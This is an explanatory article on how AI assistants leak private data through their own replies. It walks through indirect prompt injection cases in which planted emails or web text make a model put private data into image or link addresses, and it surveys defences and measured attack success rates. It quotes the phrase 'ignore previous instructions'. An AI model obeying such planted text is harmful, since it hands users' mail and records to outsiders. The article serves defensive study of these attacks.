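# Data leaks through an AI assistant's own answers

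## How an answer can carry data out

An AI assistant can leak private data through the answers it writes. Many products connect an assistant, which runs on a large language model (LLM), to a user's mail and documents so that it can answer questions about them. Developers often withhold riskier abilities, such as sending mail or running code, which leaves the reply as the assistant's only output. But replies can contain images and links, and people pass them on. An outsider who influences the reply can use any of this for exfiltration, which means getting private data out to someone who is not entitled to it. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), a software developer's blog, reported a dozen affected products in June 2025, when EchoLeak, an attack of this type on Microsoft 365 Copilot, became public.

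### A planted email

In December 2025 the security company PromptArmor found such a leak in Superhuman, a mail program with a built-in assistant. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes the attack. The attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions for the assistant, and the victim doesn't have to open it. When the victim later asks for a summary of the last hour's mail, the assistant's search returns the attacker's email along with the private ones. In that email, the attacker claims that the user must be able to give feedback on the search results through a Google form and supplies the form's address. The attacker owns the form. As instructed, the assistant copies the contents of the other emails into the form's address and uses that address as the source of an image in its reply. The victim's browser requests the image to display it, Google's server treats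 the request as a completed form, and the attacker finds the emails among the form's responses.

PromptArmor extracted the full text of several sensitive emails in one reply and parts of more than 40 emails in another test. The testers wrote the instructions in white text on a white background, but visible text would also have worked because nobody needed to look at the email. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the Monday after a Friday-night report and deployed further fixes until 11 January 2026.

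The same pattern appeared that spring in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* reconstructs an attack in which a user asks for help sorting email, one message contains planted instructions, and the reply includes an image address filled with the text of other messages. Codex did not show the user the emails as it worked through them. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Both products could do more than answer questions, but neither attack needed those other abilities. Both attacks were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the leak was possible but provide little evidence of how often criminals have used it.

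### From Markdown to a web request

The image can carry data out because of how chat programs display text. Models usually write in Markdown, a notation that uses a few punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and pictures. The user's program converts this into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser displays the result. The whole process is called rendering.

Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a 2023 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how a Markdown image becomes a web request in Microsoft's search assistant. A Markdown image consists of a caption and a web address. The chat program turns it into an HTML image tag with that address as its source, and the browser connects to the address immediately, without asking the user, as it does for other web images. The address may end in a list of named values, which the browser sends as part of the request. If the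 model has filled those values with private text, the request delivers that text to the server. The server does not need to hold a real picture. In a variant that PromptArmor found in Superhuman Go, the attacker's server returned a single grey pixel.

Reading the stolen data takes no skill either. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites routinely log the addresses visitors request, so the attacker only has to open the log. Rehberger showed that a comment or an advertisement on a web page was enough to extract other text from the same page. In the demonstration, the image appeared a couple of turns after the model read the planted text, so a user would have had little reason to connect the two. Microsoft fixed the flaw about two months after the report.

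In the Superhuman case, the company had already set a Content Security Policy (CSP), a rule that limits which sites the browser may load a web page's images and other material from. The policy permitted Google's document domain, where Google also hosts its forms.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the technique as AML.T0077, *LLM Response Rendering*, in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE defines it as an adversary getting a model to put private data into a reply in a form that the user cannot see when the reply is displayed, after which the data is sent out. The usual example is an image that automatically sends a request to the adversary's server. The definition fits the Superhuman and Codex attacks exactly, but it leaves out answers that leak data even though the user can see everything in them.

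### What has to come together

The leak begins with private data in the model's context, which is the text the model uses to write its reply. The context holds the developer's instructions, the conversation and whatever the assistant has retrieved to answer the question. Data that the assistant can access but has not retrieved is not yet exposed, although planted instructions may cause the assistant to retrieve it.

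Untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an outsider could have written or altered, has to enter the same context as the private data. Microsoft (2025) lists web pages, incoming email, shared documents and tool results as examples, and adds that a plain text file is enough. Models that accept images, audio or video can take in instructions through those too. How often private and untrusted material share a context depends on the product. PromptArmor rated the danger lower in Grammarly's assistant than in Superhuman Go because Grammarly's appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions, whereas Superhuman Go read web pages and connected to mail, payment and project software.

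The model writes its reply from this mixture. For data to leak, a receiver must then be able to observe the reply or something the reply sets off. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the two ends of this chain with terms from older security engineering. The attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a point where data can leave it. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way for data to leave.

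Untrusted content can influence the reply through indirect prompt injection, in which the assistant follows instructions planted in content it reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues showed, on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on test applications of their own, that an attacker with no access to the conversation could steer it by leaving text where the system would retrieve it. An attacker can put the text on a page that a search will find, send it by email, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. A short first instruction can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

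### Why the model follows planted text

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes the weakness to LLMs receiving data and instructions through one channel. Telephone networks once had a similar flaw. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how a new signalling system fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel.

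NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is command and which is data. Whether LLMs can have an equivalent fix is disputed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be prevented this way. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the line between them. An LLM only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, so there is no such line to enforce. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that outsiders may always be able to misdirect.

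Developers try to separate text by source with role tags, which label each stretch as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how those tags affect the model internally. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in five different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, they found that style overrode the tags. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under their correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text.

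This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent give up data, the success rate rose from 2% when measured confusion was lowest to 70% when it was highest. That is a correlation, but another experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests a causal link. When they forged reasoning in the model's own style to justify harmful requests, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Rephrasing the same arguments in a different style cut that to 10%. The models were from OpenAI's 2025 generation, and the agents in the data-theft tests uploaded files with a command-line tool, so the percentages do not apply to leaks through a reply. The mechanism plausibly does, because the confusion occurs before the model writes anything.

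Models do not obey every planted instruction. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for such instructions and confirmed about 12,000 on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Scans of internet-facing servers added about 3,300 more. About 70% of the total were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Few looked like attempts at theft. The most common template asked for random numbers, and others promoted a website, protected content from AI systems or tried to expose bots. When the researchers fed such pages to 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text, and fell to about 1% or less when the input preserved the page's structure. But the search relied on a list of known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", so it could find only crude instructions.

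Skilled attackers disguise their instructions as ordinary messages. OpenAI describes a planted email from 2025 that read like routine correspondence about a restructuring and said the assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one particular user request. A filter has to do something close to detecting a lie to recognise such a message, often without the facts that would expose it. OpenAI also reports that most attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But an attacker who can send another email for free does not need a high success rate.

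### The routes to an outsider

Images are the best-documented automatic route, but other automatic requests can also leak data. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link that appears in a chat, which is known as unfurling. Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) passed on Rehberger's warning about unfurling, and PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* later found the popular agent OpenClaw exposed to it in Telegram's default configuration. A link on an ordinary web page leaks data only if someone clicks it, but a preview makes the same type of request automatically. This makes the attack zero-click, meaning that it needs no action by the victim beyond normal use. Automatic requests can also leak data before a user approves or rejects an AI's edit. In another case, PromptArmor extracted salary expectations and candidate notes from a hiring tracker through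 an edit that an AI had proposed. Rejecting the edit didn't prevent the leak, because the browser had already requested the image inside it.

If nothing in a reply loads automatically, the attacker needs the user's help. The reply can offer a link with private data in its address and a plausible reason to follow it. MITRE's *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* lists citations and recommended follow-up actions among the parts of a reply that an adversary can manipulate to look trustworthy, and readers of AI answers have learned to see citations as a sign of reliability. Users also carry text out themselves when they paste an answer into a public page or forward a draft. Microsoft counts this human step as a protection, since Copilot in Outlook writes a draft that the user must approve and send. This protection depends on how well the user reads the draft, and the user would miss a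 message hidden in the choice of words (steganography).

An answer can leak data even when no attacker is involved. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that drafts an email to John's manager and mentions that John is talking to other employers.

A reply may also reach readers or programs that its user never thinks about. Du and colleagues note that search engines indexed ChatGPT conversations which users had shared by link, and that deleting a conversation from the user's history did not remove the shared copy. A defence in one display protects only the people who read the answer there, as PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* shows. The researchers built a mock tool for checking bank customers' identities, with a second model that screened the assistant's answers. Planted web text led the assistant to write an image address containing a customer's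 details, and the second model blocked the answer. The blocked answer remained in OpenAI's log viewer, where a developer would go to investigate. The viewer rendered Markdown, so opening the log sent the customer's data to the attacker. The company that ran OpenAI's bug reports closed this one as "not applicable" in December 2025, but OpenAI reopened it the following month and began work on a fix.

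The most direct leak happens when the assistant answers someone who is not allowed to see the data, so the data does not have to be sent anywhere else. Companies give assistants access to databases that individual employees cannot open, and MITRE's *Data from AI Services* describes adversaries who use that access to collect what they could not reach directly. According to NIST, someone can often extract database rows just by asking for them, even when the assistant was supposed to summarise those rows only in general terms.

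### Three kinds of adversary

NIST classifies attackers by what they control, and the classification matters here because a defence against one may do nothing against another.

The outsider has what NIST calls resource control, the ability to alter documents or pages that the system will read. The attackers in the Superhuman, Codex and Bing cases were outsiders. The outsider never talks to the assistant, and the victim is the legitimate user, so the data has to leave the user's screen. Blocking images and links therefore hinders the outsider.

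An unauthorised asker has query access, meaning they can ask the system questions. The answer appears on the asker's own screen, so controls on images and links don't stop the leak. Preventing it depends on whether the assistant checks the asker's permissions before it retrieves anything.

In the remaining case, the model itself has been compromised. Someone with control of the model has changed its parameters, or someone with control of the training data has planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when triggered. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and safety training. Such a model could put private data into its answers even if every email in the inbox were harmless, so a filter that searches incoming text for instructions would not detect the attack.

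### Where tool calls begin

Leaks through an assistant's tools or code execution differ from leaks through its answers because they depend on abilities that a developer can withhold, whereas every assistant has to reply. ATLAS lists leaks through tools separately, as AML.T0086. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes how an adversary has the agent send an email, create a document or update a customer record, with the stolen data among the inputs.

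Besides the image leak in Superhuman's mail assistant, PromptArmor found that the assistant's web search could open any address. Planted text could therefore make the assistant itself visit the attacker's site with inbox data in the address. The two flaws needed separate fixes, such as blocking images in replies and removing web search.

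## The case for fixing the display

The image leaks in Superhuman, Codex and Bing Chat all ended with the victim's browser sending a request to a server where the attacker could read it. Without that request, the planted instructions would have produced only an odd reply, which is why some people treat the leak as a fault in the display. The program that shows the reply, called the client, is ordinary software, and its developer decides which outside servers it may contact. If it contacts none, an attacker who has fooled the model still can't get data out this way.

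Microsoft takes roughly this position. It separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model writes. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but regards deterministic detection of planted instructions as an unsolved research problem. It therefore tries to design products so that a successful injection doesn't harm the customer. The company compares this to how software makers handle memory bugs. They can't find every bug, so they add safeguards such as stack canaries, test values that reveal when a program has overwritten memory it shouldn't have.

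A display rule is also practical. Engineers can list the HTML elements that make a browser contact a server and test the rule against each one, but nobody can list every way to phrase a malicious email. The rule keeps working when the developer switches to a new model, and the assistant keeps its access to both private mail and the web. Even so, Microsoft doesn't rely on the display alone. In *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, it tells developers to combine deterministic and probabilistic layers of defense.

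### The precedent of cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is an attack in which someone gets code onto a website, for instance by posting it as a comment, and later visitors' browsers run it as if the site's owner had written it. Web developers have two main protections. One is output encoding, in which the site replaces the characters that HTML uses for markup, such as angle brackets, with codes for displaying them, so browsers show the attacker's code as text instead of running it. The other is a content security policy (CSP), which specifies which scripts the browser may run, so that the browser blocks code the encoding missed. Neither protection depends on detecting whether a comment is malicious.

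In a chat program, the model's reply takes the place of the comment. A browser has the line between commands and data that David C found missing in an LLM, and every reply has to cross it to reach the screen. A client that treats the reply as untrusted text can decide exactly which parts become working images and links.

Experience with XSS also suggests that such a fix might contain the problem without eliminating it. Web developers know how to prevent XSS, but Microsoft (2026) finds that protection works only when a site treats untrusted data as data at every step of rendering, and that many sites apply partial controls that attackers get around. Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) reports a steady stream of new cases, some in recently built applications, despite CSP and libraries designed to be secure by default.

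The comparison is also weaker because encoding suits comments, which never need to run code, while an assistant's reply often does need links and pictures. A link can also leak data even when every program handles it correctly, since the browser is supposed to send a web address to the server named in it. A chat client therefore has to decide which addresses are acceptable.

### Images

The simplest defence is to remove images hosted on outside servers. A sanitiser, a program that strips unwanted elements from text, does this before the client displays the reply. The browser never receives the images' addresses, so it can't request them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a sanitiser in the company's Gemini assistant that "identifies external image URLs and will not render them". Google concludes that the automatic image leak in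 EchoLeak doesn't apply to Gemini. The security company Tenable also observed Gemini filtering images when it tested the assistant from outside.

A sanitiser has to recognise every notation that the client will turn into an image or link, and Markdown allows several. Copilot's link filter missed one that puts the address separately from the link's text, according to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of that attack. Sanitising the finished HTML is easier because the different notations have all become the same type of tag.

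Many products need to show some images, such as charts or staff photographs. The client can keep those and drop the rest by using an allowlist, a list of the only web addresses a program may load or link to. This blocks an attacker's own server, but it protects the data only if no listed site will store or forward it for a stranger. Superhuman's list failed that condition because it included Google Forms. OpenAI adds that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A client that checks only the first site can therefore end up contacting the attacker's.

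A CSP makes the browser enforce the allowlist. The company's server sends the policy with the page, and its image rule names the permitted sources. The browser checks each image against this rule before requesting it, and checks again if a server redirects the request. This check runs after the sanitiser, so it can stop an image that the sanitiser missed. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that Microsoft used a CSP to fix Bing Chat in May 2023. However, data can still leak if the list includes an unsafe source. Only browsers enforce the policy, so an app that draws replies with its own code needs a separate check. The image rule also has no effect on a link that the user clicks.

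Some clients load pictures through an image proxy. The client rewrites each image address so that the browser requests the picture from the company's own server, which fetches it from the original site. The original site no longer receives the user's network address or cookies, but it still receives the image address, including any private text the model put there. A proxy that fetches any address it is given is a relay, meaning a trusted server that passes data on to untrusted ones. It can defeat a CSP, because the browser sends requests only to a permitted site.

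To prevent exfiltration, a proxy has to refuse addresses that the model has composed. For example, it can copy the pictures in an email when the email arrives, before the model reads anything, and let replies show only those copies.

### Links

An ordinary link does nothing until the user clicks it, so the client has more time to act and can involve the user. Gemini checks links using Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. If a user asks for a summary of a document that contains a malicious link, Gemini replaces the link with "suspicious link removed".

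Microsoft's SafeLinks service checks links in Copilot Chat when the user clicks them, so it can catch a site that became dangerous after the reply appeared. When Microsoft introduced this check in spring 2025, it stopped redacting links in Copilot Chat's replies.

Both checks depend on the site's reputation, so they may miss an attacker who registers a new domain or uses a form on a respectable site. Checkmarx, a software security company, compared Copilot Chat with Gemini and credited Gemini's sanitiser with preventing automatic image leaks. But it found that links could still leak data if the victim clicked one.

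A warning page gives the user a chance to stop after clicking a link. In Colab, Google's online programming notebook, the client puts a google.com address in front of each link, so clicking it opens a Google page that asks the user to confirm the destination. The outside server receives nothing until the user agrees. Embrace The Red found that links to Google's own domains skipped this page.

The warning helps only if the user can tell what the address contains. Ordinary addresses often contain strings that look meaningless, and an attacker can have the model encode private text to look like one of them. OpenAI also argues that frequent warnings train people to click through without thinking. A client should therefore warn rarely, so it needs a way to identify the risky addresses.

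### Rules about the exact address

OpenAI's method checks whether the exact address was already public, regardless of the site's reputation. The company runs a crawler, a program that discovers web pages much as a search engine does and records every address it finds in an index. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or an image automatically, the software looks for the full address in that index. If the address is there, the software loads it. Otherwise it tells the model to try another site, or shows the user a warning headed "Check this link is safe" and waits for a decision.

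Nobody can write an address containing a conversation's contents before the conversation takes place. Suppose an attacker wants a user's salary. The attacker can publish a web address and wait for the crawler to record it, but once the model adds the salary to the end, the address no longer matches the index. Likewise, the plain address of the form in the Superhuman attack might be public, but the version filled with the victim's emails would not be. An exact-address rule can therefore stop leaks through reputable sites that an allowlist would permit. OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's data, and an attacker may still learn something from which public address the model chooses.

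OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url. The company says the confirmation can show the user what information would go to the other site, and that the mechanism also covers pages opened by its Atlas browser and Deep Research agent. Some links that trigger a confirmation are harmless, such as OpenAI's example of a car-search link that reveals that the user lives in London, which the user may be happy to share. If a site opts out of being catalogued by OpenAI, ChatGPT shows the confirmation for every link to that site.

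Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that its Claude models use to read web pages. The tool fetches an address only if that address has already appeared in a user's message, in a result from one of the developer's own tools, or in an earlier web search or fetch. An address that appears only in Claude's own writing doesn't count. Otherwise, planted text could get Claude to write an address containing private data and then fetch it. A chat client could apply the same rule to images and links in replies.

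A newer version in Chinese, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, describes a gap in the default settings. Results from the developer's tools count as permitted sources of addresses, even when they repeat something Claude wrote. If one of those tools runs code, Claude can write a program that prints a newly built address, which then counts as already seen. Developers can close this gap by excluding that tool from the permitted sources. The software also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or access key, unless the same credential appears in the developer's instructions or the text of a user's message. It rejects any address longer than 250 characters, which limits how much a single request can carry.

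Willison (2025) liked the idea of enforcing such a rule in the harness, the ordinary software around the model, but had hoped for a stricter version that allowed only addresses from the user's prompts. Under Anthropic's rule, an attacker's web page can add addresses to the permitted set as soon as Claude reads it. Willison (2026) later reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the design, which Anthropic has since closed. The English documentation had already warned that some risk remained and advised developers not to use the tool where Claude handles both sensitive data and untrusted input.

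The two rules fail in different cases. A parcel-tracking link in the user's inbox is private, so OpenAI's index probably won't contain it and the user will see a warning. Anthropic's rule would allow the link once a mail tool had returned the email. But it would also allow an address that an attacker had just planted in an email, provided Claude didn't alter it, while under OpenAI's rule the user would see a warning until the crawler had found that address. Both rules are meant to block addresses that the model has just built from private text, which the Superhuman and Codex attacks relied on.

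### One reply through every layer

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an assistant to summarise the week's mail about a supplier's offer. A planted email contains an instruction for the model to send out the highest price the manager will pay. The assistant replies with an accurate summary, three images and three links. The client removes outside images, checks the reputation of links, sets a content security policy (CSP) that permits only the company's own image server, and looks up the exact address of any link the manager clicks.

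| Part of the reply | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image on the attacker's server, with the price in its address | The sanitiser removes it | The address points outside the company |
| The same image in a notation the sanitiser misses | The browser blocks it | The CSP does not list the attacker's server |
| Logo on the company's image server | The browser displays it | The CSP lists that server |
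| Link to a known phishing site | The client removes it | The site has a bad reputation |
| Link to the attacker's new site, with the price in its address | The client shows a warning after a click | The site has no reputation yet, but the index lacks this address |
| Link to a public news article about the supplier | The article opens normally | The index contains the exact address |
| The summary | The manager reads it | No layer examines the wording |

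The price can now reach the attacker's server only if the manager clicks the link and ignores the warning. A developer who doesn't want to depend on the manager's judgement can remove all unverified links, though this also removes some useful ones. If the developer added an image proxy that fetches any address, the second image would appear to come from the company's own server, so the CSP would allow it and the proxy would send the price to the attacker. These layers leave the summary unchanged, so they would not catch a message hidden in its wording.

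The outcome also depends on where the manager reads the reply. Telegram could fetch a preview of the attacker's link before the manager saw any warning, as PromptArmor found with OpenClaw. The company can remove images and links on its own server before sending the reply to any app, but a CSP or a warning page protects only the clients that use it. Embrace The Red considers incomplete adoption the last real-world risk in OpenAI's design, because some OpenAI developers may not know the protection exists. OpenAI introduced an early form of its address check in December 2023 but left it out of the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone.

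## The case for models that refuse planted instructions

If the model in the purchasing manager's example had ignored the planted email, it would have written an ordinary summary and the client would have had nothing to remove. The main argument for hardening the model is that resistance takes effect before the model writes its reply, so it covers images, links, previews and hidden messages, as well as routes nobody has thought of yet. The assistant can still show pictures and cite websites, and every product that adopts a more resistant model benefits. But the protection applies only to the outsider's attack, because someone asking for data without authorisation doesn't need planted instructions.

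Models got much better at refusing planted instructions in 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that when models controlled a web browser without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 80% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, but in only 1 of 148 against the later Claude Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post that Willison (2026) quoted.

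### Training, screening and asking

In adversarial training, developers expose the model to attacks and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. OpenAI generates attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. Academic researchers have built similar defences. StruQ trains a model on prompts with separate sections for instructions and data. Some of the data sections contain planted instructions, which the model learns to ignore. SecAlign shows the model one response that ignores a planted instruction and one that obeys it, and trains the model to prefer the first.

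Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in an email or a web page. Ye and colleagues found that writing style can override the role tags this ranking relies on. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Existing attacks got past its hierarchy 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another. Developers who can't retrain a model can reinforce the ranking in the prompt by marking untrusted text so that it stands out (spotlighting) or repeating the user's request after it (sandwiching).

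Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic runs "prompt injection probes" that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. An assistant that can only answer would instead need an output classifier that reads its replies.

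A classifier can score perfectly on one set of attacks and miss most of another. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of Attention Tracker, a detector that separated attacks from harmless text without error on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another benchmark. It missed all of them once the attackers added separator tokens. Planted instructions can also manipulate a classifier built on a language model. The EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier in a working product.

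Developers can also have the assistant ask the user before it does anything risky. This works for actions such as sending mail, where there is an obvious moment to ask, but images in a reply load immediately, which leaves no such moment. The assistant could instead ask before following an instruction found in an email, or the client could ask before opening an unfamiliar link, as ChatGPT does. The user then has to judge whether the request is genuine, which is hard with a message like OpenAI's restructuring email.

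### Measured success rates

The security company Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5 provides a baseline for 2025. The test used Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attacks, on coding tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Shade succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with one hundred.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. Each scenario in these tests is a single task with a place where the attacker can plant text.

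| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collection of known attacks | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% chance that the attacker succeeds | Not reported |
| Coding, older version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
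| Operating a computer through its screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | No successes |

Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks in its collection from public competitions because they worked on several models. Tool use is probably the category closest to a mail assistant, and no attack in it succeeded against Fable 5.1 within fifteen attempts. Across the whole collection, the lowest attack success rate for another developer's model was 9.2% at fifteen attempts, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

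The computer-use figures also show how quickly models have improved. In February, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 in this setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, or about 14%.

OpenAI reports direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, separately from indirect ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for the next model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Planted emails are indirect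 attacks, so the relevant failure rate is about 2.9%. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank their models against each other. Both companies released newer models in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers OpenAI's, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Anthropic's in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic's tests all involve agents that take actions, so they don't directly measure how often planted text would get a model to put a data-carrying link in a summary. A model may be less likely to refuse this, since adding a reference to a summary looks more innocent than deleting files or transferring money. The perfect browser result also relied partly on the classifier that blocks tool calls, which would have nothing to block in an assistant that only writes replies.

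### What repeated attempts add

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7%, that gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for one hundred. Shade achieved only 33.6% and 63.0%, so its attempts were correlated. A case that had resisted many attacks was more likely to resist the next one.

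These numbers fit a simple statistical model in which attacks never succeed in 37% of cases and each attempt on the other 63% succeeds about 7.5% of the time. The overall success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for one hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other assumptions could produce the same figures, but this model shows that the success rate need not keep rising towards 100%. Narisetty and colleagues say the rate climbs towards certainty with repetition, but the three measurements don't establish that. Still, a 63% chance of success after one hundred attempts is far too high for an assistant that handles confidential mail.

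Attackers can also send one email to many people. Anthropic gives the example of a thousand inboxes. If a 4.7% success rate carried over to mail assistants, that email would compromise 47 of them on average. At 0.1%, it would compromise one. An email that fools one copy of an assistant may fool most of the others, because they all run the same model. Such correlation wouldn't change the averages, but it would make extreme results more likely.

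### Attackers who know the defence

The main objection is that these rates depend heavily on the attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues examined twelve published defences. The original evaluations had used fixed sets of attacks, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which they tuned to each defence using their knowledge of it.

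Attacks broke most of the twelve defenses more than 90% of the time, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Spotlighting and sandwiching failed against over 95% of attacks, and the classifiers PromptGuard and Model Armor failed against over 90%. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, failed against 96%. Human testers reached a 100% success rate. Adversarial training, prompt markings and classifiers all failed in much the same way, so it is hard to blame one badly designed product.

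Some adaptive attacks require access to a model's internals. Jia and colleagues raised the success rate against StruQ to nearly 100% on one benchmark by using the model's internal calculations to search for an effective string of text. An attacker can do this with a downloadable model but not with Claude or ChatGPT, whose internals are secret. But human testers don't need that access, and an automated attacker can learn from a model's replies alone.

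Anthropic accepts that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security", and its results support this. The older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 on coding tasks. A stronger version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model on the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5 also did worse on Gray Swan's collection of known attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave an attack success rate of 2.0% at fifteen attempts in July. The rate was 4.8% by September, after Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report and changed how the test handled blocked requests.

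Fable 5.1 did better than its 56.87% suggests. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, it passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was among those. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 and resisted every attack. That is strong evidence of progress, but Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on new ones, so an attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 might do better. The 56.87% is also more relevant to users, who get whichever model the classifier selects.

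Newer models are not always more resistant. The older Claude Sonnet 5 withstood the stronger Shade better than Fable 5.1 did. When Sonnet 5 used extended reasoning, 19.47% of attack attempts succeeded.

### Layers without a guarantee

Developers reply that no single defence has to stop everything. Anthropic considers its coding tests harsher than real attacks, because the attacker in them, Shade, trains on the exact scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated failures may give the attack away. Anthropic also argues that an attacker has to get past both the probes on the way in and the action classifier on the way out. Cherny put the attack success rate against Opus 5 with every layer in place at "~0", according to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*.

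Anthropic's coding results show why it is unsafe for a developer to multiply two layers' failure rates as if the layers failed independently. With the stronger Shade, turning on the probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, or by about four-fifths. Against Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning, the same probes cut it only from 19.47% to 15.76%, or by about one-fifth. The attacks that fooled Sonnet 5 were apparently often ones the probes also missed. The probes also help less against repeated attempts. With them on, Shade still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5.

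OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Narisetty and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because models have no reliable internal boundary between instructions and data. They think training and filtering can reduce the number of successful attacks but can't guarantee that a model will refuse planted instructions. They prefer to enforce rules outside the model, though they note that those defences have faced few adaptive tests.

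## The case for withholding a capability

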